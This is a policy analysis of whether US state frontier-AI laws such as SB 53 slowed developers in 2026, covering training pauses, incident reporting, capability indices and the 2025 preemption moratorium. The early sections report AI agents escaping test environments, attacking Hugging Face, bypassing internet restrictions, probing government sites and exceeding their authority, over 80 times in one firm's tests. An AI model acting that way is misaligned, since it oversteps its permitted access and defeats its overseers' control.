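The longest known interruptions came after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a security test. On 7 August, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new, stricter controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (August 2026).

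Eleven days later, OpenAI announced that it had paused, for two weeks, some of the reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). OpenAI also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). It began releasing the model, as GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September.

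Anthropic disclosed in July that its Claude models had left their test environments and entered the systems of three outside organisations, Engadget reported. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), the company said it had stopped outside evaluations of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI paused again in September, and press reports gave two explanations, both concerning the behaviour of its agents. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026), an agent in a training run got around a restriction on its internet access on 20 September, and the company then stopped all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's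 agents had probed US government websites. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* named the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau as two of the agencies affected.

OpenAI then shelved the public release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). Meta also delayed a Muse model that year, and Mark Zuckerberg cited safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026).

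| Interruption in 2026 | Length | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic restricts Mythos, April | Open-ended | The model's ability to find software vulnerabilities |
| Federal government bars foreign users from Mythos, June | Not stated | A federal decision |
| OpenAI pauses training to prepare models for release, August | 2 weeks | Security after the Hugging Face incident |
| OpenAI delays its largest planned reinforcement learning run, August | Until 28 August | Security after the Hugging Face incident |
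| Anthropic pauses riskier training environments, August | Several weeks | Alignment and security, after its models entered outside systems |
| OpenAI pauses training and tool use for its most capable models, September | Until it has more safeguards | Agents' unauthorised behaviour |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Open-ended | The model exceeded its authority in tests |
| Meta delays a Muse model | Not stated | Safety and security |

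None of the reported causes of these pauses is a state law requirement. SB 53 gives California no power to order such pauses, and most of them affected training, where the law requires least.

Google shelved Gemini 3.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was suspended after its launch. The federal government restricted Mythos in June, the same month that Anthropic published a system card for Fable 5, but the timing doesn't establish that the government caused the suspension. Because the causes of both cases are unconfirmed, neither is evidence for or against the claim that state laws slow developers.

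### Whether SB 53 contributed unseen

A company might not disclose that a state law influenced its decision to delay a model. For example, if its lawyers warned that releasing the model would breach its framework, the company could truthfully say that it wanted more time for safety, without mentioning the law.

The August pause of work on Astra is the best candidate for this kind of influence. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards during development once a model reached the Critical level. Soon after finding that it couldn't rule out that level for Astra, OpenAI stopped the internal work that lacked those safeguards. If OpenAI would have broken its commitment without SB 53, the law caused some of the delay.

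But OpenAI made that promise in April 2025, five months before Newsom signed the law, and by August 2026 it had strong reasons apart from the law to keep it. Its agents had just attacked another company, and a second incident involving a more capable model could have driven away customers and led to federal restrictions. It's also unclear whether SB 53 still covered the promise, because OpenAI had by then named a different document as its legal framework.

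Anthropic's pause is even harder to attribute to a binding promise. In February, the company dropped its general pledge to pause, but it still paused some training in August. It therefore seems to have been responding to what its models had done rather than to a written commitment that the state could enforce.

SB 53 might also have had an effect by making concealment riskier. Some employees who saw a model evade its controls could report it to the state with legal protection, so managers had more reason to act before anyone reported it. But the law doesn't protect most employees, and managers would have risked a leak to a journalist even without it. This effect was probably small compared with the pressure that followed the public disclosures in July, though even a large effect would leave little evidence.

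On 4 September 2026 the legislators who wrote the three state laws, Scott Wiener of California, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois, asked the leading companies to negotiate a pacing agreement that outsiders would verify. They expected the technology to advance faster than governments could act, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). They acted as though their laws were not controlling the pace, but all three want stronger rules, so they had some reason to stress the limits of the existing ones.

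Developers' internal documents could settle the question. They might show, for example, that staff considered a model ready on 1 June but lawyers held it until 15 June because of SB 53, a two-week delay. No such record is public, but the lawsuits against OpenAI could lead to the release of some.

### Incident reports

Since January, developers and members of the public have been able to report critical safety incidents through a confidential California state website. The state hasn't published how many reports it has received. The statute exempts the reports from public records requests (text published by the law firm Sidley), and the first anonymised summary isn't due until 1 January 2027. The attorney general must start publishing anonymised reports on whistleblowers' disclosures at about the same time, according to the National Law Review.

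Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack on Hugging Face, the best-known incident of the year, "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to Mission Local. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI's disclosure, and those didn't trigger the law either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

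The Institute for Law & AI was less certain, calling the answer "far from clear" for Hugging Face. Three of the law's four categories require kinds of actual harm that the attack didn't cause, so only the fourth, for models that deceive their developers, could apply.

That category is open to dispute. A prosecutor could argue that the exclusion for tests that provoke deception doesn't apply, because OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, and that agents able to break into another company increase catastrophic risk. OpenAI could answer that escaping from a test isn't the same as deceiving the people who run it. Snow's statement suggests that Cal OES would side with OpenAI, but only a court could settle what the statute means.

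Many other incidents may also have fallen below the threshold. According to the state's complaint against OpenAI, the company told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These are incidents OpenAI reported, not 80 confirmed attacks. Whether OpenAI filed any of them with Cal OES isn't public.

SB 53's reporting rules can hardly have slowed OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face incident, because they didn't cover it. A broader rule might not have slowed it either. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on 20 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), and announced the incident the next day, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). That was well within California's 15-day deadline and also within the 72 hours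 that New York and Illinois will allow.

Even a duty to report all 80 losses of control would mainly take staff time. If each report took ten hours, the total would be 800 hours, less than half of one employee's working year. Reporting would delay training only if the people writing the reports were also needed to restart it.

The narrow definition is a bigger problem for the law's aim of giving legislators evidence, because legislators learned about July's most serious incident from the companies involved. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer and colleagues urged California to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. In September Newsom ordered his agencies to recommend how to cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

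### The pace of releases

Developers kept releasing models at short intervals under SB 53. Anthropic published the system card for Claude Fable 5 in June and had Claude Opus 5 out in July. It released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, according to 9to5Mac's *Anthropic upgrades Claude with new Fable 5.1 model, details here* (September 2026), and Opus 5.5 on 22 September, according to Reuters' *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026). SB 53 requires a separate release report for every new or substantially modified frontier model, and these dates show that it doesn't impose a wait of months between models. It could still have delayed each release by a few days.

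Counting releases can overstate progress, because a company can release many models that barely improve on the last. A better measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single score. If SB 53 had delayed the best models, the highest score to date should have fallen behind its earlier trend.

Epoch estimated in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the highest score was rising by about 15 points a year after April 2024. That estimate used data up to December 2025, so it describes progress just before SB 53 took effect. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. About 13 months later, the trend would predict

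150 + 15 × 13/12 ≈ 166.3

GPT-6 Astra scored 167 when OpenAI released it in September 2026, according to Epoch's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026). That put the frontier about 18 days ahead of the earlier trend.

That lead is too small to mean much. The two scores are rounded to whole numbers, so the difference between them could be wrong by up to a point, which equals 24 days at 15 points a year. Epoch also revises old scores when it updates the index. It gave OpenAI's o1 model 142.3 points in one edition and 142.7 in a later one, a change equal to about ten days. And if the true trend was 14 points a year, as Epoch estimated from a later set of data, Astra was about seven weeks early rather than 18 days.

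If GPT-5 was a little above or below the trend in August 2025, any calculation that starts from it will also be off.

The index is more useful for ruling out long delays. Suppose SB 53 had held back the frontier by six months, or 7.5 points. Without the law, the best model in September 2026 would then have scored 174.5, and progress since GPT-5 would have averaged almost 23 points a year instead of 15. Developers now use their models for some of their own research, which could have sped up progress that much, but the speedup would have had to cancel the law's effect almost exactly.

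The effect of a delay on the index also depends on where the delay happens. If every finished model waits two weeks for its paperwork while the developer trains the next one, the public frontier stays two weeks behind and grows at its old rate. If the law instead adds two weeks to the training of each model, and a company trains three models a year one after another, progress that used to take 52 weeks would take 58. The index would then rise about 13.4 points a year instead of 15. The gap would be only 1.6 points after one year, which is still difficult to separate from error, but nearly 5 points after three years. A small delay that accumulates could therefore be detectable in the index by 2028, if nothing else changed the trend.

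### The lack of a control group

Researchers can't properly measure SB 53's effect because they have no similar developers outside the law to compare with those it covers. The law applies to any large developer that does business in California, so OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI all became subject to it on the same day. Companies exempt from its heavier duties are smaller or use much less computing power, so their schedules would differ even without the law.

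The closest substitute is to compare closed American models, which the public can use only through their developers' services, with open models, which anyone can download. Many of the best open models come from Chinese companies, which OpenAI has argued are unlikely to obey state laws. Epoch estimated in *Open-weight models lag state-of-the-art by around 3 months on average* (October 2025) that open models were about three months behind shortly before SB 53 took effect. If the law had then delayed the closed models by a month without affecting the open ones, the gap should have shrunk to about two months.

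There is little sign that open models have closed the gap. In September 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led a separate index, run by the company Artificial Analysis, with 58 points. Xiaomi claimed 46.3 for its best open model, according to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (September 2026). Artificial Analysis uses a different scale from Epoch, so this 12-point gap can't be converted into months to compare it with the earlier estimate.

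Even two matching estimates would be weak evidence. American export controls limit the chips that Chinese companies can buy, which could widen the gap even if SB 53 narrowed it. Chinese developers can also train on the outputs of American models, so a delay to an American release might hold them back too. Some open models come from American companies that must also follow the law.

Comparing each company with its own past also makes it hard to isolate the effect of state laws. The European Union's rules for general-purpose models started to apply in August 2025, five months before California's SB 53 took effect. Companies had also known since September 2025 that SB 53 was coming, so some may have changed their plans early. By the second half of 2026, the effects of the hacking incidents were large enough to hide any delay of a few days caused by paperwork.

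Another way to look for delays is to compare release dates by location. When European rules have held up a product, companies have often launched it in the United States first. A developer delayed by SB 53 could likewise have released a finished model elsewhere and withheld it from Californians until the report was ready. The training pauses of 2026 don't fit that pattern, because they stopped the work itself, regardless of where the customers were. But a company might prefer to wait a few days everywhere rather than shut out its home state, so comparing release dates would also miss a short delay.

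A better comparison may be possible when a developer's revenue passes $500 million. The developer takes on the heavier duties the following January, while its staff and models stay much the same, so a researcher could compare the time between final safety test and release for models released before and after that date. The result would describe only one company, though, and the reasons for its rapid growth might also change how fast it released models.

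## Whether states are adding conflicting or stricter rules

States have mostly copied one another's frontier laws, and no developer appears to face two state requirements that it can't meet at the same time. The prospect of stricter laws is a stronger argument for preemption than conflict between existing ones. In November 2026, Governor Newsom proposed that California set mandatory safety standards, require outside testing during training and gain the power to shut models down.

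### How few state bills concern frontier models

CCIA's count of 1,134 state AI bills introduced and 131 enacted in 2025 is a poor measure of frontier regulation. MultiState's *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025* gives slightly higher totals for the full year, with 1,208 introduced and 144 enacted. Of those 144 laws, 67 restricted deepfakes. Only 28 imposed requirements on private companies, and most of those applied to particular industries or uses. Two of the 144, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, were frontier laws.

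The share is similar among bills that didn't pass. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025) tracked 210 bills that could affect private companies and classed six or seven of them (2.9 percent) as frontier or foundation-model bills. It put another 5.4 percent under "AI safety". Even if all of those also concerned frontier models, the total would be about 20, or less than 2 percent of CCIA's 1,134.

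The number of state frontier AI laws is growing slowly. Besides the three main ones, Connecticut now has a narrower law. The lawyer Tam, in *United States*, describes it as focused on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers.

### How the texts converged

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that after Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, legislators in California, New York and Michigan wrote new bills that relied more on transparency and less on liability. The bills overlapped but differed in whom they covered and what they required.

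An earlier version of California's bill required independent audits from 2030. To address opposition, legislators dropped the audits and the attorney general's power to adjust definitions by regulation, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. An early version of New York's bill also required outside audits, and it protected whistleblowers, but the final text left out both provisions. New York then adopted California's revenue test and casualty threshold, and added loss of control to its list of risks.

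Illinois combined the two laws, taking the 72-hour deadline and registration from New York and the whistleblower rules largely from California. It also restored the audit that both states had dropped. A pending Massachusetts bill, S. 2630, is closer to California's law, with the same revenue threshold and 15-day deadline, according to CSIS.

Michigan's HB 4668 departs furthest from the template. As CSIS describes it, the bill would cover a developer that had spent more than $5 million on computing for one model and more than $100 million for all its models over the previous 12 months. Revenue wouldn't matter, so a start-up with no sales could have the full duties. The bill would require outside audits but let developers decide whether and how to report incidents. CSIS judged in mid-2026 that the bill was not close to passing and thought legislators might drop the $5 million test, as New York's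 had.

### Two forms to file, or two duties in conflict

Two laws conflict when one forbids what the other requires. If California made developers publish the full results of their bioweapons tests and New York banned publishing them, no developer could obey both. The three frontier laws don't conflict, because each sets minimum requirements and lets developers do more.

A developer that reports incidents within 72 hours meets the ordinary deadline in all three states, and it can use the same framework in each. Registration and the audit add work in one or two states, but no other state prohibits them.

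Differences in interpretation are a more realistic problem. New York's regulator could decide that an incident like the Hugging Face attack is reportable, although a Cal OES official has said the attack wasn't reportable under California's law. A developer would then have to tell New York that a critical safety incident had occurred while telling California that it had no duty to report one. Its lawyers would need to word both statements carefully, but both could be true.

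Because the state laws set minimums, a developer can comply with all of them by meeting the strictest, but another state's law can make the strictest rule stricter. If California shortened its deadline to 48 hours, the shortest of the three deadlines would fall from 72 hours to 48. Opponents of state laws therefore have a better argument that the rules are getting stricter than that they conflict.

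### California's measures after SB 53

The first measures California enacted after SB 53 apply mainly to auditors. Governor Newsom signed both, SB 813 and AB 1405, in September 2026. According to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems for safety, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and standards for their independence. As described there, neither law requires developers to obtain an assessment before training or releasing a model.

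On 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up both laws. Under the new deadlines, reported in Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*, the state must publish its criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027 and finish the main work on the register by 1 December 2027. The register deadline is a month before Illinois's audit duty begins, so California's register could help developers find an auditor for Illinois. But a month leaves developers little time, and Illinois would still apply its own test of independence.

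Newsom also asked for recommendations on tougher laws, including some ideas from SB 1047, which he had vetoed. The agencies' report, which he presented in Washington on 18 November, goes well beyond SB 53. Its proposals would take effect only if the legislature enacted them, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January 2027, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

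Some of the proposals would add little delay. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists a 48-hour deadline for incident reports, whistleblower protection for contractors and former employees, and disclosure of how much computing power a developer uses to automate AI development. Four others could change when a developer trains or releases a model.

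Under the most far-reaching of these, the state would set baseline safety standards, and licensed outsiders would test each large developer's models against those standards throughout training, development and deployment. The delay would depend on whether training could continue during the tests. If a developer had to pause a training run four times for five days each, the run would take 20 days longer. If it could keep training while the testers worked, the delay might be close to zero.

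The governor's summary doesn't mention a licence for each release, but a mandatory standard can work like one, because a developer whose model fails it has to fix the model or break the law. Under SB 53, by contrast, the developer writes the standard itself. In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey defended mandated transparency partly because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. The same objection applies to state-written standards, and an outdated test could delay a model without making anyone safer.

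The report also suggests that state officials, rather than developers, might assign auditors to companies. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a state senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs. Assigning auditors would reduce that pressure, but developers could no longer pick an auditor who was available. If the law required an auditor's findings before release and the only suitable auditor were busy for three weeks, the developer would have to delay the release.

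A separate California proposal would require developers of large systems to show they can shut down their models, and would let the state order a shutdown. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report by Anadolu Agency, says officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. The order would take effect immediately, but a developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed.

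How often the state could interrupt a developer's work depends on the wording of the second condition. OpenAI has told the state that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The state could have interrupted OpenAI's work repeatedly if each of those counted as a serious risk. But if only an attack like the one on Hugging Face counted, the state would rarely use the power, and perhaps only after the developer had already stopped the model.

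The last of the four is a power to limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input. This could delay a developer far more than any disclosure rule. Suppose a research project takes 12 months with people doing most of the work and 8 months with AI systems doing much of it. A strict limit could delay the project by up to 4 months. A narrow limit that covers only models designing their successors with no human involvement might cause no delay if the company kept people in charge.

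### Bills in other states

Democrats gained six governorships in November 2026, for a total of 30, and took full control of government in six more states. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) concluded in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that states might move faster than Congress. But the campaign promises they describe mostly concerned issues such as data centres and digital surveillance. The election results make more state AI laws likely, though not necessarily more laws on frontier AI.

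The clearest plan outside California is from Doug Fiefia, a Republican who intends to reintroduce his Utah bill in 2027. Keith reported that Utah legislators are also considering mandatory audits. Like California's experts, they worry about companies choosing and paying their own auditors.

| Measure | Status | Would it affect training? | Would release depend on approval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Enacted September 2026 | No | No |
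| California's November recommendations | Need legislation | **Yes**: standards, outside testing, shutdown orders and limits on self-improvement | No licence announced, but failing a mandatory standard could block release |
| Michigan HB 4668 | Pending in mid-2026 | Audits only | No |
| Massachusetts S. 2630 | Pending in mid-2026 | No | No |
| Utah's frontier bill | Withdrawn; sponsor plans to reintroduce it | No | No |

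The entries for Michigan and Massachusetts are based on CSIS's comparison, which doesn't describe an approval step in either bill. CSIS also found that the strictest state proposals had failed while milder ones became law. The hacking incidents of 2026 may have changed the politics enough for stricter bills to pass. Newsom now supports several ideas from the bill he vetoed.

### How a future law can slow a developer now

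A frontier developer plans years ahead because it has to order chips, secure electricity and design its training system long before a training run starts. It may therefore react to a possible law before any legislature passes it.

Suppose a company is designing a run for 2029 and thinks there is a 30 percent chance that California will require outside testing during training. If the law passes and the company isn't ready, it will spend 60 days rebuilding its system to give testers access. It could avoid this by spending 5 extra days on the design now. Without preparation, its expected delay is

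0.30 × 60 = 18 days

The company should therefore prepare. Preparing delays it by 5 days whether or not the law passes, so even a bill that fails can slow it down. On these figures, preparing makes sense whenever the chance that the law passes exceeds 5/60, or about 8 percent.

A company can also speed up because it expects new rules. A developer that thinks California will limit AI self-improvement in 2028 has a reason to finish its most automated research in 2027. This would be a bad result for the law's supporters, because the company might take less care as it rushes to finish before the limit starts.

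Preemption would remove this uncertainty only if developers believed that Congress wouldn't soon adopt similar rules. A company that expects either California or Congress to require outside testing will prepare for it.

No developer is known to have changed a training plan because of a state bill. Grande (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*, reported that on 30 November 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI separately renewed their calls for tighter rules, citing their own decisions to pause testing and releases. A company that was privately changing its plans to avoid regulation would be unlikely to ask for more of it, although a large company might if it expected the rules to hurt its competitors more.

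### Where companies build and invest

Future laws could also affect where a company puts its data centres. *The Balkanization of American AI Policy*, an opinion article in the student publication Stanford Review, describes a hypothetical ban on storing private data in Northern Virginia, which has a large share of America's cloud computing. Companies couldn't move their buildings, so the state could threaten a ban to win concessions. A developer that feared this might build in a state it expected to stay lenient, or spread its data centres across several states.

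The existing frontier laws give developers little reason to relocate, because moving wouldn't exempt them. Location would matter more under some of the November proposals. A company might move its training to another state because it doubts that California could order computers there to be shut down. But if its headquarters and staff stayed in San Francisco, California courts would probably still have power over the company.

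The investment figures show no sign that AI capital is leaving California. The state attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, according to an August report cited in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. The newspaper describes this as both about 90 percent of the national total and three times more than all other states combined. These descriptions don't match, because three times as much as all other states combined would be 75 percent of the total, and 90 percent would be nine times as much.

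About half of the money was linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, which were already based in San Francisco. Without that money, California would have $183 billion. The other states would have about $122 billion if California's original share was 75 percent, or $41 billion if it was 90 percent. California would still have between 60 and 82 percent of the remaining money.

This is decent evidence that SB 53 hasn't driven investors out of California, but much weaker evidence about whether the law slows AI developers. Venture capital is counted where a company is based, which may not be where it trains its models. Since moving wouldn't free a company from SB 53, investors had little reason to leave even if they disliked the law. The August report also came out before Newsom's order and the November recommendations, so it can't show how investors reacted to them. A better test would compare California's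 share of venture capital before and after a law that companies could avoid by moving.

### Convergence without Congress

Defenders of state laws can answer concerns about future laws by pointing to how the existing ones developed. New York rewrote its act to resemble California's without the federal government forcing it to. OpenAI's strategy of "reverse federalism" depends on other states doing the same.

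Some evidence points to more copying among states. CSIS found that legislators in different states had coordinated their work and been advised by many of the same experts, companies and advocacy groups. The Cato Institute's *States Remain AI Regulatory Leader* describes two larger networks: the National Conference of State Legislatures, which has formed a working group on AI rules, and the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that has written model legislation. But if Democratic states followed one and Republican states the other, the country could end up with two templates.

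Convergence also answers only part of the objection, because it reduces the burden of differing state rules but doesn't stop the common standard from becoming stricter. If California required testing during training and every other state copied it, developers would have a uniform rule that could slow them more than today's three laws do. People who mainly want consistency could accept that, but Thierer and others who want lighter regulation could not.

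Some supporters of the state laws welcome stricter rules. Ziosi and colleagues wrote that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter" in American AI governance. Newsom presented his November plan as "a template" for federal regulation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026). He wants Congress to adopt it or let states go further. In August a bipartisan group of attorneys general, including California's, also urged Congress to regulate large AI developers, CBS News reported.

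Audits will probably be the first hard test of whether states can keep their rules consistent on their own. Illinois requires a developer to hire an auditor, while California may license auditors and perhaps assign them. A developer could comply with both by paying for two audits, but its safety staff would have to work on each one. The states could avoid this by agreeing to accept each other's audits, much as California and New York may already accept equivalent federal incident reports.

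## What the 2025 moratorium and the executive branch's efforts would change

The moratorium that the House passed in May 2025 would have stopped California and New York from enforcing their frontier laws until the summer of 2035. After the Senate rejected it, the Trump administration turned to lawsuits, funding conditions and agency statements. Those efforts may have helped push Colorado to rewrite a law on discrimination by AI systems, but there is no public sign that they have removed any duty under SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

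### Three versions of the moratorium

House Republicans put the moratorium in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the tax and spending bill central to Trump's agenda, and passed the bill by 215 votes to 214. For ten years, no state could have enforced any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems (text reproduced in Transparency Coalition, *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws*, 2025). States could still have passed such laws, but Senator Maria Cantwell thought they were unlikely to bother if they couldn't enforce them (*Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*, 2025).

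Republicans were using budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority but restricts provisions that have little to do with the budget. The House bill also gave the Commerce Department $500 million to modernise federal computer systems. Representative Jay Obernolte, who later co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, called the moratorium "a necessary term and condition" of that spending, according to DLA Piper's *Ten-year moratorium on AI regulation proposed in US Congress* (2025). He hoped the ban wouldn't have to last the full ten years.

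To satisfy the Senate's rules, Ted Cruz rewrote the ban as a condition on money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, which had $42.45 billion to extend internet access. His version would have added $500 million to the program and required states that took a share to stop enforcing their AI laws for ten years.

Senators disagreed about how much money a state would risk by refusing. Cruz said the condition applied only to the new $500 million. The Center for American Progress (2025), a left-leaning think tank, argued in *The Senate’s AI Pause May Take Billions in State Broadband Funds Hostage* that the condition in the 25 June draft could apply to the whole program, because the draft covered all money spent under the broadband statute. Two days later the Senate released a revised text that would have let a state decline the new money and keep its existing funds,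 according to *The AI moratorium*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI. But a state that accepted the money and then enforced an AI law could have lost everything it had received from the program.

Under that bargain, Utah would have risked far more than it stood to gain. It had been allocated $317 million, according to Cantwell's *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*. If the government had divided the new money in the same proportions as the old, Utah's share would have been about $3.7 million. To get it, the state would have put the original $317 million at risk for a decade.

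California and New York could have afforded to decline the funding, so the Senate version might have left the two main frontier laws in force while poorer states gave up theirs.

On 30 June, Cruz and Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee agreed on a softer version of the moratorium. It cut the ban to five years and exempted "generally applicable" laws on subjects like child safety, deceptive business practices and the use of a person's likeness, if they didn't place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Cantwell objected that the commerce secretary could still force states to take the money, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing to Protect*.

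The table assumes that each version became law on 4 July 2025, when Trump signed the budget bill, and counts from the date each state law takes effect.

| Version | States covered | Ban ends | SB 53 unenforceable for | RAISE Act unenforceable for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House | All | July 2035 | 9.5 years | 8.5 years |
| Senate, 27 June | Those that take the new money | July 2035 | 9.5 years, if California takes it | 8.5 years, if New York takes it |
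| Cruz and Blackburn | Those that take the new money | July 2030 | 4.5 years, if California takes it | 3.5 years, if New York takes it |

### The 99–1 vote

Blackburn withdrew from the deal within hours, saying its wording was unacceptable to the people who most needed protection from AI abuses. She then joined Cantwell and others in proposing an amendment to remove the moratorium. The Senate adopted it at 4:24 a.m. on 1 July, according to the Senate Press Gallery's floor log (2025). Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against it.

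The margin exaggerates how many senators opposed preemption. *Senate Scraps AI Moratorium* (Neenan, 2025) reported that Cruz voted against his own provision once he had lost. He said the compromise would have passed "easily" if Blackburn had stuck to it. That is a sponsor's guess, but a deal he and Blackburn both backed would certainly have won far more than one vote.

The vote also had little to do with frontier models. Opponents talked mostly about children, deepfakes, robocalls and broadband funding. Many of them were Republicans, and Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now* counted 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general against the proposal. A senator could have voted to protect Tennessee's law against AI copies of singers' voices without having any view on safety frameworks.

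At the time of the vote on the moratorium, California's frontier bill, SB 53, did not yet include its main transparency duties. Scott Wiener proposed them in the week after the vote, according to *The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025). Hochul had not yet signed New York's RAISE Act.

### How the ban would have applied to the two frontier laws

The House text would have barred states from enforcing almost all of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because neither law fit either of its two exceptions.

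The first exception was for laws whose primary purpose and effect was to make AI easier to deploy. Such a law could not impose design, documentation, liability or similar requirements on AI, unless federal law imposed them or a general law imposed them equally on comparable technology. Safety frameworks and release reports are documentation requirements that apply only to AI. New York's registration fee would have failed a further condition, that any fee be based on cost and treat AI like comparable systems.

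The other exception preserved any provision "to the extent" that breaking it carries a criminal penalty. SB 53 and the RAISE Act rely on civil penalties, so the exception wouldn't have protected them as written. But a state legislature could have qualified for it by passing a harsher law, such as one making it a misdemeanour to release a frontier model without a report.

California's whistleblower rules would have had the best chance of surviving, because the state could have argued that a ban on firing an employee who reports a danger regulates employers rather than AI models. That argument is much weaker for a duty to publish a model's test results.

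The compromise wouldn't have protected the frontier laws either. It exempted generally applicable laws, and a statute with a threshold of 10^26 training operations applies to almost nobody outside AI.

The moratorium might have covered even laws that never mention AI. The House text seems to have been meant to spare general laws that treat AI like other technology, but the drafters joined the conditions of the first exception with "and", so a consumer protection law would have qualified only if its main purpose was also to help AI. Otherwise, a state would have had to argue that the law didn't regulate AI in the first place. California relied on unfair competition and public nuisance law when it sued OpenAI in November 2026, and OpenAI could have tried to use the moratorium as a defence.

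Some scholars doubt that Congress could impose such a ban. Under the Tenth Amendment, Congress may regulate companies but may not order states to pass laws or refrain from passing them. The Supreme Court applied that rule in 2018 when it struck down a federal ban on states authorising sports betting. Ordinary preemption is allowed because it gives private companies a federal duty or a federal right. Hung (2026), writing in a Georgetown law journal, called it "a live question" whether a statute could leave no room for local rules for ten years. Defenders could have answered that the moratorium gave developers a federal right to operate free of state AI rules, much as airlines have a right to set fares free of state control. That argument is plausible, but a court would have had to accept it for a law that included no federal regulation of AI.

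### What a lab could have stopped doing

The moratorium would have lifted state duties without adding federal ones. Under the House version, a large developer could have ignored SB 53 from the day the law took effect without facing a California penalty. It could have released a model with no report, rewritten its safety framework without telling anyone, and kept incidents and its assessments of internal use to itself. The moratorium would most clearly have spared developers work on those assessments, because Phillips-Robins and Singer found that no major developer was publishing them in July 2025.

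From 2027 the developer could also have skipped New York's registration, fee and 72-hour reports. By the earlier cost estimates, it would have saved between $0.9 million and $16.5 million a year in California, and somewhat more once New York's law took effect.

It would have saved much less time. Of the documents that SB 53 requires, only the release report can delay a model's release, and it added at most five days in the earlier example. A developer in that example could have saved more time, 25 days, by breaking its pledge to withhold a dangerous model until it built new safeguards, and it would have faced no penalty.

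The moratorium wouldn't have shortened any of the 2026 training pauses, since companies attributed them to security and their models' behaviour. It would have mattered more for Newsom's November 2026 proposals, which California could have enacted under the House text but not enforced before July 2035.

The moratorium would also have blocked the RAISE Act's original ban on unreasonably risky releases, but Hochul's negotiations removed that ban anyway.

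A cautious lab might have kept complying with state laws despite the moratorium. DLA Piper noted that the text left unclear whether a state could wait out the ten years and then investigate what companies had done in the meantime. Time limits on lawsuits would probably have protected a company for what it did in 2026, but not necessarily in 2034.

### The defence bill

Supporters of preemption tried again in November 2025, when House Republican leaders looked for a way to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill that Congress almost always passes. Trump publicly supported the idea. In early December, House majority leader Steve Scalise said that the bill wouldn't include preemption and that Republicans would look for another route.

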